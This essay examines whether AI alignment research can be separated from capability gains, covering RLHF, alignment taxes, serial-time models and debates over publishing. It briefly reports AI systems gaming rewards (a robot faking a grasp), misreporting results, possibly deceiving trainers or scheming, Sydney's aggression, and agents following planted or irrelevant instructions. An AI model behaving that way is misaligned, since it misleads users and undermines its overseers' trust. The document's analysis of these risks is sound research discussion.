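# Whether AI alignment research can be separated from capability gains, and what redaction does to the decision to publish

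## What is in dispute: alignment, capability and publication

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind popularised the method in its present form in 2017, and their stated motive was safety. A machine that pursues a badly written goal can behave dangerously, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented human feedback as a way to avoid having programmers write the goal at all. Five years later OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the primary strategy for tuning large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google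 and Meta all used it.

So a technique that its inventors offered as a step towards safe AI became part of how the industry makes its products work. People who worry about the pace of AI development disagree about whether this was a success or a mistake. The wider dispute is over whether researchers can make AI systems do what people intend without also making them more powerful, and what researchers should publish when they cannot.

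### Alignment and capability

Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Capability is what a system can do when it tries, whatever its goal. Suppose someone asks a software assistant for the cheapest train to a meeting on Tuesday morning. An assistant that is aligned but not very capable might search every fare it can find, miss that the city has two stations, and book a ticket to the wrong one. A capable but misaligned assistant might be able to read every timetable in the country, yet book the first train on the list and report that no cheaper one exists. Neither its developer nor its user intended this, but its training inadvertently rewarded quick, confident reports.

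The word "try" in the definition separates alignment from capability. Someone who uses a chess program wants it to win, so if alignment meant giving users what they want, every gain in playing strength would count as a gain in alignment. With "try" in the definition, a weak chess program that plays to win is already as aligned as a strong one. The drawback is that researchers cannot observe trying directly. When a system fails, they have to infer from its behaviour whether it could not do the job or was aiming at something else.

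Alignment in this sense also does not make a system harmless. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, and warned that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse, since some users give harmful instructions.

Tests of recent systems show that alignment and capability can vary separately, at least for a narrow kind of alignment. *No More, No Less* (2026) reports tests of AI agents that work through a computer's command line and encounter both text that helps with the task and instructions unrelated to it. An agent scores well on alignment if it uses the helpful text and ignores the unrelated instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 73% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of skill at this kind of work, but scored only 23% for alignment because it often followed the unrelated instructions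 as well as finishing the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed a similar share of tasks, 70%, and scored 72% for alignment. Qwen-3.6-35B completed only 31% but scored 37% for alignment, higher than GPT-5.5. It isn't obvious that GPT-5.5 was failing to try, though, because the paper attributes low alignment scores to a weak ability to tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones, which is itself a limit on capability.

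*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) examines the same issue statistically (a POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions under incomplete information). Models differ in how well they work out which task a user wants done, and 39% of that variation was unrelated to how well they perform tasks. The evidence was stronger on Terminal-Bench (p = 0.017) than on GDPval, a set of tasks from paid occupations, where the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Most of the remaining variation was presumably related to capability, so on this evidence the two properties overlap considerably but are not the same.

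Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "alignment" for different aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three: task reliability, social judiciousness (which includes not making up facts) and takeover avoidance (AI systems not seizing control from people). These aims may conflict. The paper leaves open how often a method that reduces made-up facts also strengthens the abilities a system would need for scheming, that is, hiding its real aims from its overseers. A researcher who cares about truthful chatbots and one who fears a takeover could disagree about whether the same method was alignment progress at all.

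### How human feedback trains a model

RLHF relies on people often being able to recognise good behaviour that they could not describe in rules or demonstrate. In the 2017 work, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time a person watched two short clips of its movements and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. Software worked out a scoring rule that best explained the person's choices, the robot practised to score well by that rule, and the person then judged new clips. OpenAI reported that this took about 900 bits of feedback and less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

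For ChatGPT, OpenAI applied the same idea to text. Trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same message. A separate model, called the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then trained the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI repeated this process several times. The reward model stands in for the trainers and can score far more answers than they could read.

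The system learns from all this how to earn approval, which can be a poor guide to how well it has done a task. In the 2017 tests, one robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. ChatGPT became wordy, in part because its trainers preferred longer answers. Those faults are easy to see once someone looks, but others are not. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. "Scalable oversight" means methods for supervising AI work that people cannot easily judge unaided, and much of the research on it builds on RLHF.

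Casper and colleagues also point out that RLHF is both a technique for studying alignment and a practical tool for products that companies are about to release. They call for researchers to examine how these two uses relate.

### One model, the whole field, and what would have happened anyway

Arguments about RLHF often run three questions together:

- Does a method improve both the alignment and the capability of the model that it trains?
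- Does research on the method speed up AI development as a whole?
- Does publishing that research speed up development by more than would have happened anyway?

The usual measure for a single model is the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to align it. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, separates the three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and he put the time for later work at about three months because the team could reuse data and code.

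The tax on performance matters most here, and Leike suggests expressing it in computing power. If a model needs 100 units of computing power to get 80 questions right on a test, and the aligned version needs 120 to do the same, perhaps because it has to retry some questions, the tax is 20%. If the aligned version needs only 90, the tax is minus 10%, and the developer has a better-behaved model that is also cheaper to run.

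Developers have good reason to want the alignment tax to be low or negative. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers could switch to a rival model that was less aligned but better at what they needed. But someone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly can accept that a method has a negative tax and still think this is bad news, because a method that makes models cheaper or better advances capabilities, whatever its inventors intended.

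The number also depends on which tests the researchers run. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems searched for ways to fix ten alignment failures, and the check for lost capability covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. The paper acknowledges that a method could pass and still damage some ability outside those areas. It also treats instruction-following as a capability that alignment training should leave intact, whereas in 2022 OpenAI presented better instruction-following as the alignment gain of InstructGPT.

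A model can also become more useful through elicitation, which means bringing out an ability it already has. OpenAI said that its further training of GPT-3 "unlocks" abilities that the model already had but that users found hard to reach by wording their requests cleverly. It argued that this process used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training, too little to teach the model much. Elicitation may add no ability to the underlying model, but it lets customers get work out of the model that they couldn't before, so whether it counts as a capability gain depends on which of the two is being judged.

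Capability uplift is the advance in AI capability across the field that a piece of alignment research causes. Many writers call it a capability externality, borrowing economists' term for a side effect that falls on other people. It can differ from the effect on the model in the experiment. A tool for looking inside a model might leave that model's scores unchanged but give engineers elsewhere an idea for a better design. A method that makes one company's chatbot apologise less might please its customers without teaching anyone how to build stronger AI. Research can also cause uplift by attracting investment, and commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post from soon after ChatGPT's launch, disagreed sharply about how much investment ChatGPT had drawn into AI.

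Dual-use research is research whose results serve both a protective purpose and a harmful or accelerating one. A great deal of alignment work may fit that description, so some researchers accept some uplift if the work achieves differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that make it necessary. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, a note on what kinds of work he wanted to fund, describes differential progress as progress that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. The two are hard to compare because a month of progress on alignment and a month of progress on capability are not obviously the same sort of quantity.

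The effect of publishing depends on what would have happened if the researcher had kept quiet. Suppose a team finds a training trick that makes models both more honest and better at planning, and a rival company would have found it three months later. Publishing then brings both the safety benefit and the capability gain forward by at most three months. If no one else was looking in that direction, publishing might bring them forward by years. People who think most discoveries are close to inevitable will therefore see little benefit or harm in publishing a single paper, while people who think discoveries depend on particular teams and lucky choices will see much more.

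A researcher can give different answers to the three questions without contradiction. RLHF might have made individual models much more useful and sped up the field somewhat, while publishing it made little difference because other companies would soon have developed it. Someone else could accept the first of those claims and reject the other two.

### What a researcher can do with a finished result

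Imagine a team that has trained a model to find mistakes in computer code written by other AI systems. Human supervisors could use it to catch faulty or malicious code. A company could also use its criticisms as training material and end up with a stronger programmer. The team has five basic choices:

- Publish in full. The paper explains the method, and the team may also release its code, its data and the trained model.
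- Redact, which means publishing the document with chosen passages, numbers or methods removed. Readers might learn how many mistakes the model found, and not how the team trained it.
- Share privately, giving the full result to a few safety researchers, companies or government bodies on condition that they keep it to themselves.
- Delay, holding the paper back until a set date or until some event, such as a rival's publication of the same method.
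- Withhold, releasing nothing, possibly not even the fact that the work exists.

A team can combine redaction, tiered disclosure and delayed publication. Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail. The public might get a summary, other safety researchers a redacted paper, and an outside reviewer the full text. The team could also publish a redacted version now and the complete one in a year.

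Leike argues in the post on alignment taxes that researchers should share alignment progress freely because everyone gains when AI is better aligned with humanity. That argument is easiest to apply where capability uplift is small. Where uplift is large, the team with the code-checking model has to weigh the benefit to supervisors elsewhere against the benefit to developers of stronger programming systems, and must do so before it knows who will read the paper. If the team withholds the method, it can still publish later, but it can't take the method back once others have copied it.

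## The view that the two cannot be separated, and what follows from it

Many researchers accept that an AI system can be capable without being aligned, but doubt that anyone can separate alignment research from capability research. Anyone can read a published discovery about how neural networks behave, and people who want safer systems often need the same discoveries as people who want stronger ones. These researchers disagree widely about what follows. Some consider the capability gains a serious harm and want much alignment work to be kept private or not done. Others think the gains are real but small. A third group welcomes them, because companies adopt alignment methods that improve their products.

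### Why one discovery serves several ends

The history of science gives some reason to expect this. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all living things. Nobody could have classified either project by its eventual uses when it began. If neural networks also follow general principles, whoever discovers those principles will probably learn how to control a network and how to improve one at the same time.

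Several branches of alignment research already look like this:

- RLHF makes a language model more obedient, and also better at carrying a task through coherently.
- Research on scalable oversight has produced "critic" models, which found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. A critic can catch misbehaviour, but it can also supply cleaner data for training the next model.
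- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, lets researchers inspect a model's reasoning. It also supports activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals and could draw more capable behaviour out of it.
- Work on eliciting latent knowledge tries to get a model to reveal what it has learned but does not report. The same methods might help people use whatever AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has learned about protein folding.

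Even very abstract alignment research may not be separable from capability gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept its theoretical research secret partly because it thought the results could advance capabilities.

Alignment and capabilities are also linked commercially, because an AI system that ignores its instructions is hard to sell however clever it is. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, compares ChatGPT with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily push into doing terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he argues, AI would still be getting minor mentions on page 19 of the *New York Times*. He likens alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He calls the division between alignment and capabilities work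 a false dichotomy and thinks most concrete alignment work is capabilities work.

The effects of a piece of research are hard to predict, and alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may regard most existing work as useless or harmful, while someone more optimistic may regard the same work as a necessary first step. Much machine-learning research is neither alignment research nor capabilities research. For example, a better system for spotting defects on a production line improves performance at one narrow task but probably does not bring powerful general AI any closer, so counts of "capabilities researchers" that include the people who build such systems are misleading.

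One response is to sort research by what it studies instead of by its effects. Research belongs towards the alignment end of a spectrum if it studies a model's worst behaviour, including rare failures that the model produces only when it expects nobody to notice, and the model's internal reasoning as well as its outputs. Making models larger sits at the capabilities end because it is engineering to improve average performance, and RLHF sits fairly close to that end. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are, sits at the alignment end. But this is exactly the kind of work that MIRI kept secret, so the spectrum does not remove the problem of uplift and at most helps predict where there will be less of it.

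Whether entanglement matters depends on how much a given piece of work will advance capabilities and how soon someone else would have made the same discovery. The arguments above don't establish either, and people's estimates of both vary widely.

### Serial time: why helping alignment more may not be enough

Researchers whose work also improves capabilities often defend it by saying that it helps alignment more, which is the idea behind differential progress. Opponents of this idea respond with a toy model.

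Suppose that aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people working in parallel could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four problems that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. Suppose also that AGI is 26 years away.

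If work on the four slow problems starts now, it finishes in year 25, a year before AGI arrives, and the other 900 person-years of work can fit into any five-year stretch before then. Suppose a project would complete all 900 person-years at once but bring AGI forward by two years, to year 24. AGI would then arrive a year before the slow problems were solved, even though the project had done 90% of the alignment work, measured in person-years, and used up only about 8% of the remaining time. The 900 person-years could have been done in time without the project, but the slow problems needed the time it took away.

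The example works partly because it puts AGI exactly 26 years away. In the model, losing two years changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. The slow problems would be finished anyway if AGI were 40 years away, and unfinished anyway if it were 20. Nobody knows the date, so in practice the research somewhat raises the chance of running out of time. The size of the increase depends on how many days or years sooner the research makes AGI arrive.

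The model also depends on some important alignment problems being slow in this way. Its defenders expect that they are, and point to the history of mathematics and physics. Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have required someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas, and a new generation trained on those ideas learns enough to see what is wrong with them. If alignment requires three rounds of that, many talented newcomers arriving five years before AGI will not be enough. By contrast, many people can observe the behavior of current AI models at once.

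This is also their answer to a capabilities researcher who promises to stop at the brink, on the grounds that there will then be real systems to study and far more people willing to study them. Many more researcher-years may be available by then, but few calendar years will be left. They also doubt that the pause would happen, since several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, and excited people find reasons to carry on.

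Defenders of this argument do not oppose all alignment research that carries uplift. They are more favourable to agent foundations, where they think progress depends on slow conceptual work and so saves scarce time. They still want its researchers to avoid publishing large advances that would bring AGI closer. Unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to speed up AI, but if it does, it may do so by a lot. Mainstream research usually has a smaller effect, because somebody else would probably have had the same idea within months or years.

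### The call to stop publishing

Some people go further and ask alignment researchers to stop publishing ideas, insights and results about AI altogether. They argue that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, and that the builders have more money and computing power, so a published idea that is useful will mostly reach people who will use it to build. They also think that a few changes or mistakes are enough to turn a plan for aligned AI into a plan for unaligned AI.

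Proponents also assume that people who choose to work on alignment are probably better on average at working out what they need to know. These people would therefore be more likely to have a given insight already, and publication would mainly help those who don't. Proponents offer no evidence for this guess about the two groups of researchers. If it is wrong, and alignment researchers depend heavily on open exchange because their field is small and each speciality has few people, publication could help them more than anyone.

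The proponents also reject the common excuse that an idea is already public. They argue that attention is limited and that ideas can be more or less public, so nobody should spread a mostly public idea even slightly further. They also argue that labeling an idea as dangerous does not help, because the label draws ambitious readers to it.

They recommend that trusted alignment researchers communicate privately instead. They admit that no infrastructure for this exists, and until it does they advise people to keep their ideas to themselves. They also admit that alignment becomes harder to solve when researchers can't talk openly, but they think that would still be better than the present situation.

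One objection is that clever ideas may matter less to AI progress than proponents of this argument suppose. On this account, the big advances have come mostly from spending more money on larger networks, and researchers have persistently overrated ingenuity. A published insight about alignment would then give capabilities researchers little they could use. The best candidate for a case in which safety-minded people seriously accelerated AI would be OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which some of them deliberately pursued as a capabilities advance.

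### When aligning one system is not enough

Nielsen thinks uplift is harmful for a different reason, which would apply even if alignment researchers succeeded. Developers can align their own systems, but they can't stop other people from building unaligned ones with the same ideas. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* he points to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose first releases, he was told, were somewhat safe. Users soon found ways to make it produce fake pornography of people who had not consented. Alignment methods make AI attractive to customers, governments and investors, so they help it spread, and then other people remove the safeguards.

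*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) extends this to artificial superintelligence, which would outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Nielsen sees the main danger as the power such a system would give to whoever used it, for example someone who wanted to design a pandemic virus. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them.

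Still, Nielsen said in 2023 that he was torn about practical alignment work. He thought working on real systems was by far the easiest way to make intellectual progress, because researchers can test their ideas against reality and correct mistakes, and that it might be the only route to safe AI. But he thought it might also hasten a bad outcome while only very slightly improving the odds of a good one. His argument is strongest against the hope that a few well-behaved systems will protect everyone. It is weaker on the pace of AI, because he doesn't estimate how much sooner alignment work will bring dangerous systems.

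### Christiano's defence: real uplift, but not much of it

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, accepts that it made AI systems more useful, but argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the work was still worth doing. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what might go wrong if someone did. He wanted a working version so that people could study its failures and build on it. Two of the more ambitious ideas use the same basic techniques: debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

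He argues that the uplift was small partly because safety researchers are a small share of the field and are not trying to speed it up. Each extra person also adds less when many people already work on a problem. A rough estimate from this side of the debate is that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. An extra 10% working directly on capabilities might add only about 3%.

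Christiano also thinks other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He argues that it did little for companies' profits early on, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. As RLHF became more valuable, more people had a reason to invent it. So his team's contribution was to make it available sooner, during a period when it mattered little commercially.

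A commenter objected that this argument undermines itself. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would also have come anyway, and the work was at best neutral. Christiano replied that most science and engineering has an effect by making things happen sooner or in a different way. That seems right, but it makes both the benefit and the harm a matter of timing, so his defence holds only if the early start was worth more to alignment researchers than to everyone else.

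He concedes that much of the follow-up research he had hoped RLHF would make possible did not work well with GPT-3 and started to work only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on things that suited smaller models. He calls this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

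Christiano also argues that if safety researchers avoid useful methods, the result will be an overhang, meaning a gap between what AI systems could do and what people have got them to do. People would underestimate AI for longer and then discover its abilities abruptly. Spending would likewise stay lower for longer and then jump. He would much rather that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution, came from training runs costing $10 billion than from runs costing $1 billion, because developers who are already spending heavily have less room for a sudden increase. He also expects most of the valuable safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous, when researchers can watch real failures. He thinks these effects together cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

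The overhang argument depends on later progress making up for the earlier delay. If investment and engineering effort would take just as long to build up whenever they started, avoiding RLHF would have gained time. Christiano gives reasons to expect some catching up but does not measure it.

In a footnote added long after the post, he wildly guessed, in his words, that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not one of the top ten. He guessed that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and so brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The last two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

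### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, whom Christiano calls Oliver, found the post's claim about profits baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He first credited RLHF with most of that effect, and later with at least half. He did not think another company would soon have done the same, because the only other developer with a comparable RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

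Christiano thought that ChatGPT's success had other causes. It was easy to try, and ordinary users could talk to it directly, whereas OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers. The public had also not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He argued that people would have noticed before long anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He allowed that releasing ChatGPT might have been "a really destructive decision", but would not count $10 billion as investment that would never have happened otherwise. He suggested asking instead how many dollars were invested earlier because of the release, and how much earlier.

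He also complained that estimates like Oliver's, added up over everything that had affected AI investment, would come to far more than the whole amount in dispute. OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google and Microsoft, and the success of the underlying technology all had a claim. Oliver replied with a calculation:

- Total AI investment in 2023 would be about $200–500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google.
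- It could easily vary by about half from year to year, and about half of that variation depended on which products succeeded.
- Products therefore accounted for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT needed to be responsible for only 8–20% of that to reach $10 billion.

Christiano had been thinking of a much smaller total, and said he would probably accept an extra $10 billion, which was only 2–5% of Oliver's figure. He also withdrew part of his complaint about how the effects add up, because independent causes add in variance rather than in effect size. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

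Christiano and Oliver roughly agreed on how much investment ChatGPT had added, but disagreed on how much sooner AGI would come. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Oliver estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the extra money was directed at AGI much more than most AI spending was, and he gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. He also worried about the number of companies taking part, and thought governments would find AI harder to regulate once Google and Microsoft had committed to it. When Reuters reported an estimate of 100 million monthly users two months after launch, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's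 impact by half.

Another commenter thought Oliver's investment figures were inflated. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, with $2 of equipment for every $1 of salary, each would have to hire about 55,000 people at $300,000 a year. The commenter found a total of around $50 billion across the major companies more plausible. That does not obviously help Christiano, because $10 billion would be a fifth of the smaller total.

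All these numbers are guesses, and the range of one to four weeks covers the whole ChatGPT release. Christiano estimated a few days for his own research. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, as Oliver held, his 8–16 weeks becomes 4–8 weeks for RLHF. Christiano would assign it much less, because he thought OpenAI could have had a very similar success by training the model to imitate good conversations.

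### Two GPT models and an unruly chatbot

That last claim led to a dispute about two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both came from GPT-3.5, an improved successor to GPT-3. OpenAI used supervised training for text-davinci-002, which means the model learned to imitate examples. It used a reward model and reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003, as it had for InstructGPT. If the second model was much better, RLHF presumably deserved much of the credit for ChatGPT, which came out a few days later.

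Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models on most days for about a year agreed, saying that the big improvement came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 and that the improvement after that was much less clear. Someone else had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was obviously better the day it was released.

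Oliver thought a different case was more telling. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that became known as Sydney, and it behaved aggressively towards users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Oliver argued, Sydney showed that the next best method did not produce a commercially viable product. Someone else in the thread thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Oliver offered to bet that Sydney would still fail far more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to repair it with more supervised training and no RLHF.

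Another commenter pointed out that the two sides were measuring different things. A model might score only slightly higher on ordinary questions but hold up much better against people determined to embarrass its owner. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about how it handles such people. But Sydney differed from ChatGPT in more than its training, because it could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find.

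The comparison between the two GPT models has another flaw. OpenAI used supervised training for text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, which already counts as RLHF in the broad sense. The comparison therefore tests only the later reinforcement-learning step, and does so imperfectly, because OpenAI may also have changed the data or used other methods. A small difference between the two models would support Christiano's view that the reinforcement learning was not essential to ChatGPT, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether human feedback was essential.

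### The case for welcoming uplift

Suppose instead that RLHF did make products much better. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, treats that as an advantage. It starts from the premise that commercial pressure to build more powerful AI is enormous and practically inescapable. If aligning a system makes it worse, companies will be tempted to skip the work. If alignment makes the system neither better nor worse, they have no reason to skip it but little reason to seek it out. If it makes the system better, competition forces even a company that cares nothing about safety to adopt it.

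The post's extreme case is a technique that would eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI and improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it. No such technique exists. The post gives RLHF as a weak early example, since the leading developers adopted it mainly because their products needed it, but describes it as imperfect and unlikely to work for much more powerful systems. The post also warns against advancing capabilities before robust techniques of this kind exist, and against passing off capability gains as safety work.

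Its authors had surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers who were working on grants. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capabilities than they were. The survey shows that fears about uplift had not persuaded most of these researchers to avoid such work, but they may be wrong, and people whose own projects might cause uplift have a stake in the answer.

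One objection in the comments on *The case for a negative alignment tax* was that a technique has no single tax, because its effect depends on what people use it for. For example, an AI agent that reviews the likely consequences of an action before taking it could check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Building the review may well improve the agent, but the ethical check still takes a little extra time, so the alignment part has a small positive tax. Similarly, if a company told its RLHF raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, the model would probably be no less capable, and users who dislike refusals might prefer it.

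The authors replied that some techniques inherently improve both properties, and that RLHF is the best example so far. They argued that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and the raw model beneath it, and that this difference goes far beyond whether the model refuses requests. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that can keep the helpfulness training and drop the harmlessness training is under competitive pressure to do so. The adoption argument works only for techniques whose safety benefit nobody can remove.

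Another commenter separated three things that people call an alignment tax. It can mean how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one. It can mean how much harder it is to build safe transformative AI than whatever kind is most likely to be built. Or it can mean how much the average piece of alignment work reduces AI's usefulness. When RLHF improves a chatbot, only the third is negative, and the other two can remain large and positive. The authors accepted the distinction but answered that a powerful enough technique could still steer developers towards safe systems, though nobody has yet found such a technique.

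A further objection was that alignment work that improves a company's product still costs the company something if it could have improved the product more cheaply another way. This objection doesn't apply to RLHF if RLHF was the cheapest available way to make chatbots useful, but it isn't clear how many other alignment techniques would meet that condition.

The post's evidence beyond RLHF is thin. The authors say that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, and not only the final answer, improves both alignment and capability. Their strongest evidence is OpenAI's o1 models, which did better at difficult problems and scored four times higher on one test of how well they resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. But a commenter noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 this way. The other main proposal is to build something like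 empathy into AI systems, so that they automatically take others' interests into account. The authors suspect that this would make AI both safer and more capable, but they present it as a direction for research.

The harshest critic argued that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse because it trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. A model can then look well behaved while the underlying problem is unsolved, and researchers may relax. This critic preferred to judge RLHF by its effects on society. Someone could use it to train a program that detects spam accounts, or to train spam accounts that pass as human, and the second is probably easier. The authors answered that without techniques like RLHF, advanced models would readily explain to anyone how to make anthrax or a bomb. The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. A model's refusal to help with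 a bomb reduces misuse, but it is little evidence of whether a much more powerful system would resist human control.

### What divides the three conclusions

Much depends on whether the same advances would have happened anyway. Oliver thought that particular people and decisions had changed the course of AI, and that RLHF might have arrived much later without OpenAI's safety researchers. Christiano gave more weight to underlying forces, such as better models and the demand for useful products, which he thought would have produced RLHF or a substitute before long. The case for a negative alignment tax goes further and treats the push towards powerful AI as more or less fixed. If that is right, holding back a useful method gains little time, but if it is wrong, people who recommend such methods are helping to create the pressure they describe as inescapable.

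The model of serial time can be used to convert estimates of acceleration into estimates of risk. In the earlier example, the four slow problems need 25 years. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, bringing it forward by two years raises the chance of running out of time by four percentage points. Bringing it forward by four weeks, the top of Christiano's range for ChatGPT, raises it by about 0.15 points, and Oliver's 16 weeks raises it by about 0.6. These figures are illustrative and depend on the forecast, but they show that someone can accept the whole serial model and still think one piece of research does modest harm. Oliver still had reason to worry if human survival is at risk and many research groups each bring AGI forward by a few weeks.

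The model measures time in calendar years of human thought, so it would also change if AI systems could take over some of the slow conceptual work. The last years might then be more useful than the earlier ones, as Christiano expects for other reasons. People who fear losing serial time tend to doubt that anyone would use those last years well.

The deepest disagreement is about whether useful methods help with the hard parts of alignment, such as cases where people can't judge what a system has done, or where it behaves well only until it has the chance to do otherwise. Christiano thinks RLHF is a first step towards handling these cases, because researchers can create such failures in the laboratory and improve the training until it prevents them. He grants that if the whole approach can't work, most of RLHF's benefits would be unreal, which would be a powerful argument against it. He calls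 the chance that models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions "a completely open empirical question", and thinks existing arguments can't justify putting it at 90% rather than 50%.

He also responds to the objection that RLHF hides problems. Researchers can still train models without it, or give a model a weak overseer and check the results with a stronger one. And if RLHF did not exist, companies would cover up the same faults with cruder fixes. He does not think that leaving small problems unsolved would push the industry to look for deep solutions. Someone who thinks it would, or who thinks the deep solutions lie in theory unrelated to any commercial method, will see little benefit to weigh against even a few days of acceleration.

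## The view that safety progress can be separated by measurement

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, thinks researchers should measure whether alignment work advances capabilities. Much of the argument over this question rests on analogy, memory and guesswork. He and his colleagues hold that only some safety properties improve whenever models become more capable, and that safety researchers should work on the others. They think nobody can reliably tell the two groups apart by argument alone.

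### A ratio, then a stricter rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave an early version of this view in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction. They warned that attempts to make AI safer can make its dangers arrive sooner. They wanted researchers to report a method's effect on general capabilities alongside its effect on safety, and to improve the ratio between the two. As a more cautious policy, they suggested that safety research should avoid raising general capabilities at all. They gave truthfulness as an example of a goal that sounds like safety but predictably brings capability gains.

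The ratio of safety gain to capability gain is an awkward measure. Suppose one project produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability, and another produces 1 unit of safety and no capability. The second has an infinite ratio, but the first may do much more good. Subtraction handles this better. It values a project at S − X × C, where S is the safety gain, C is the capability gain, and X is the amount of safety needed to make up for one unit of capability. If X is 3, the first project scores 7 and the second scores 1. If X is 10, the first scores 0 and the second still scores 1. The stricter rule, which allows no capability gain, spares researchers from estimating X, which they have an incentive to set too low when judging their own work. But it rules out the first project even when X is small.

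Supporters of the rule use "general capability" to mean broad abilities such as reasoning and planning, not commercial value. A bank might buy a chatbot because it is harder to trick, even if it reasons no better than other chatbots. Supporters would not count that commercial advantage as a capability gain.

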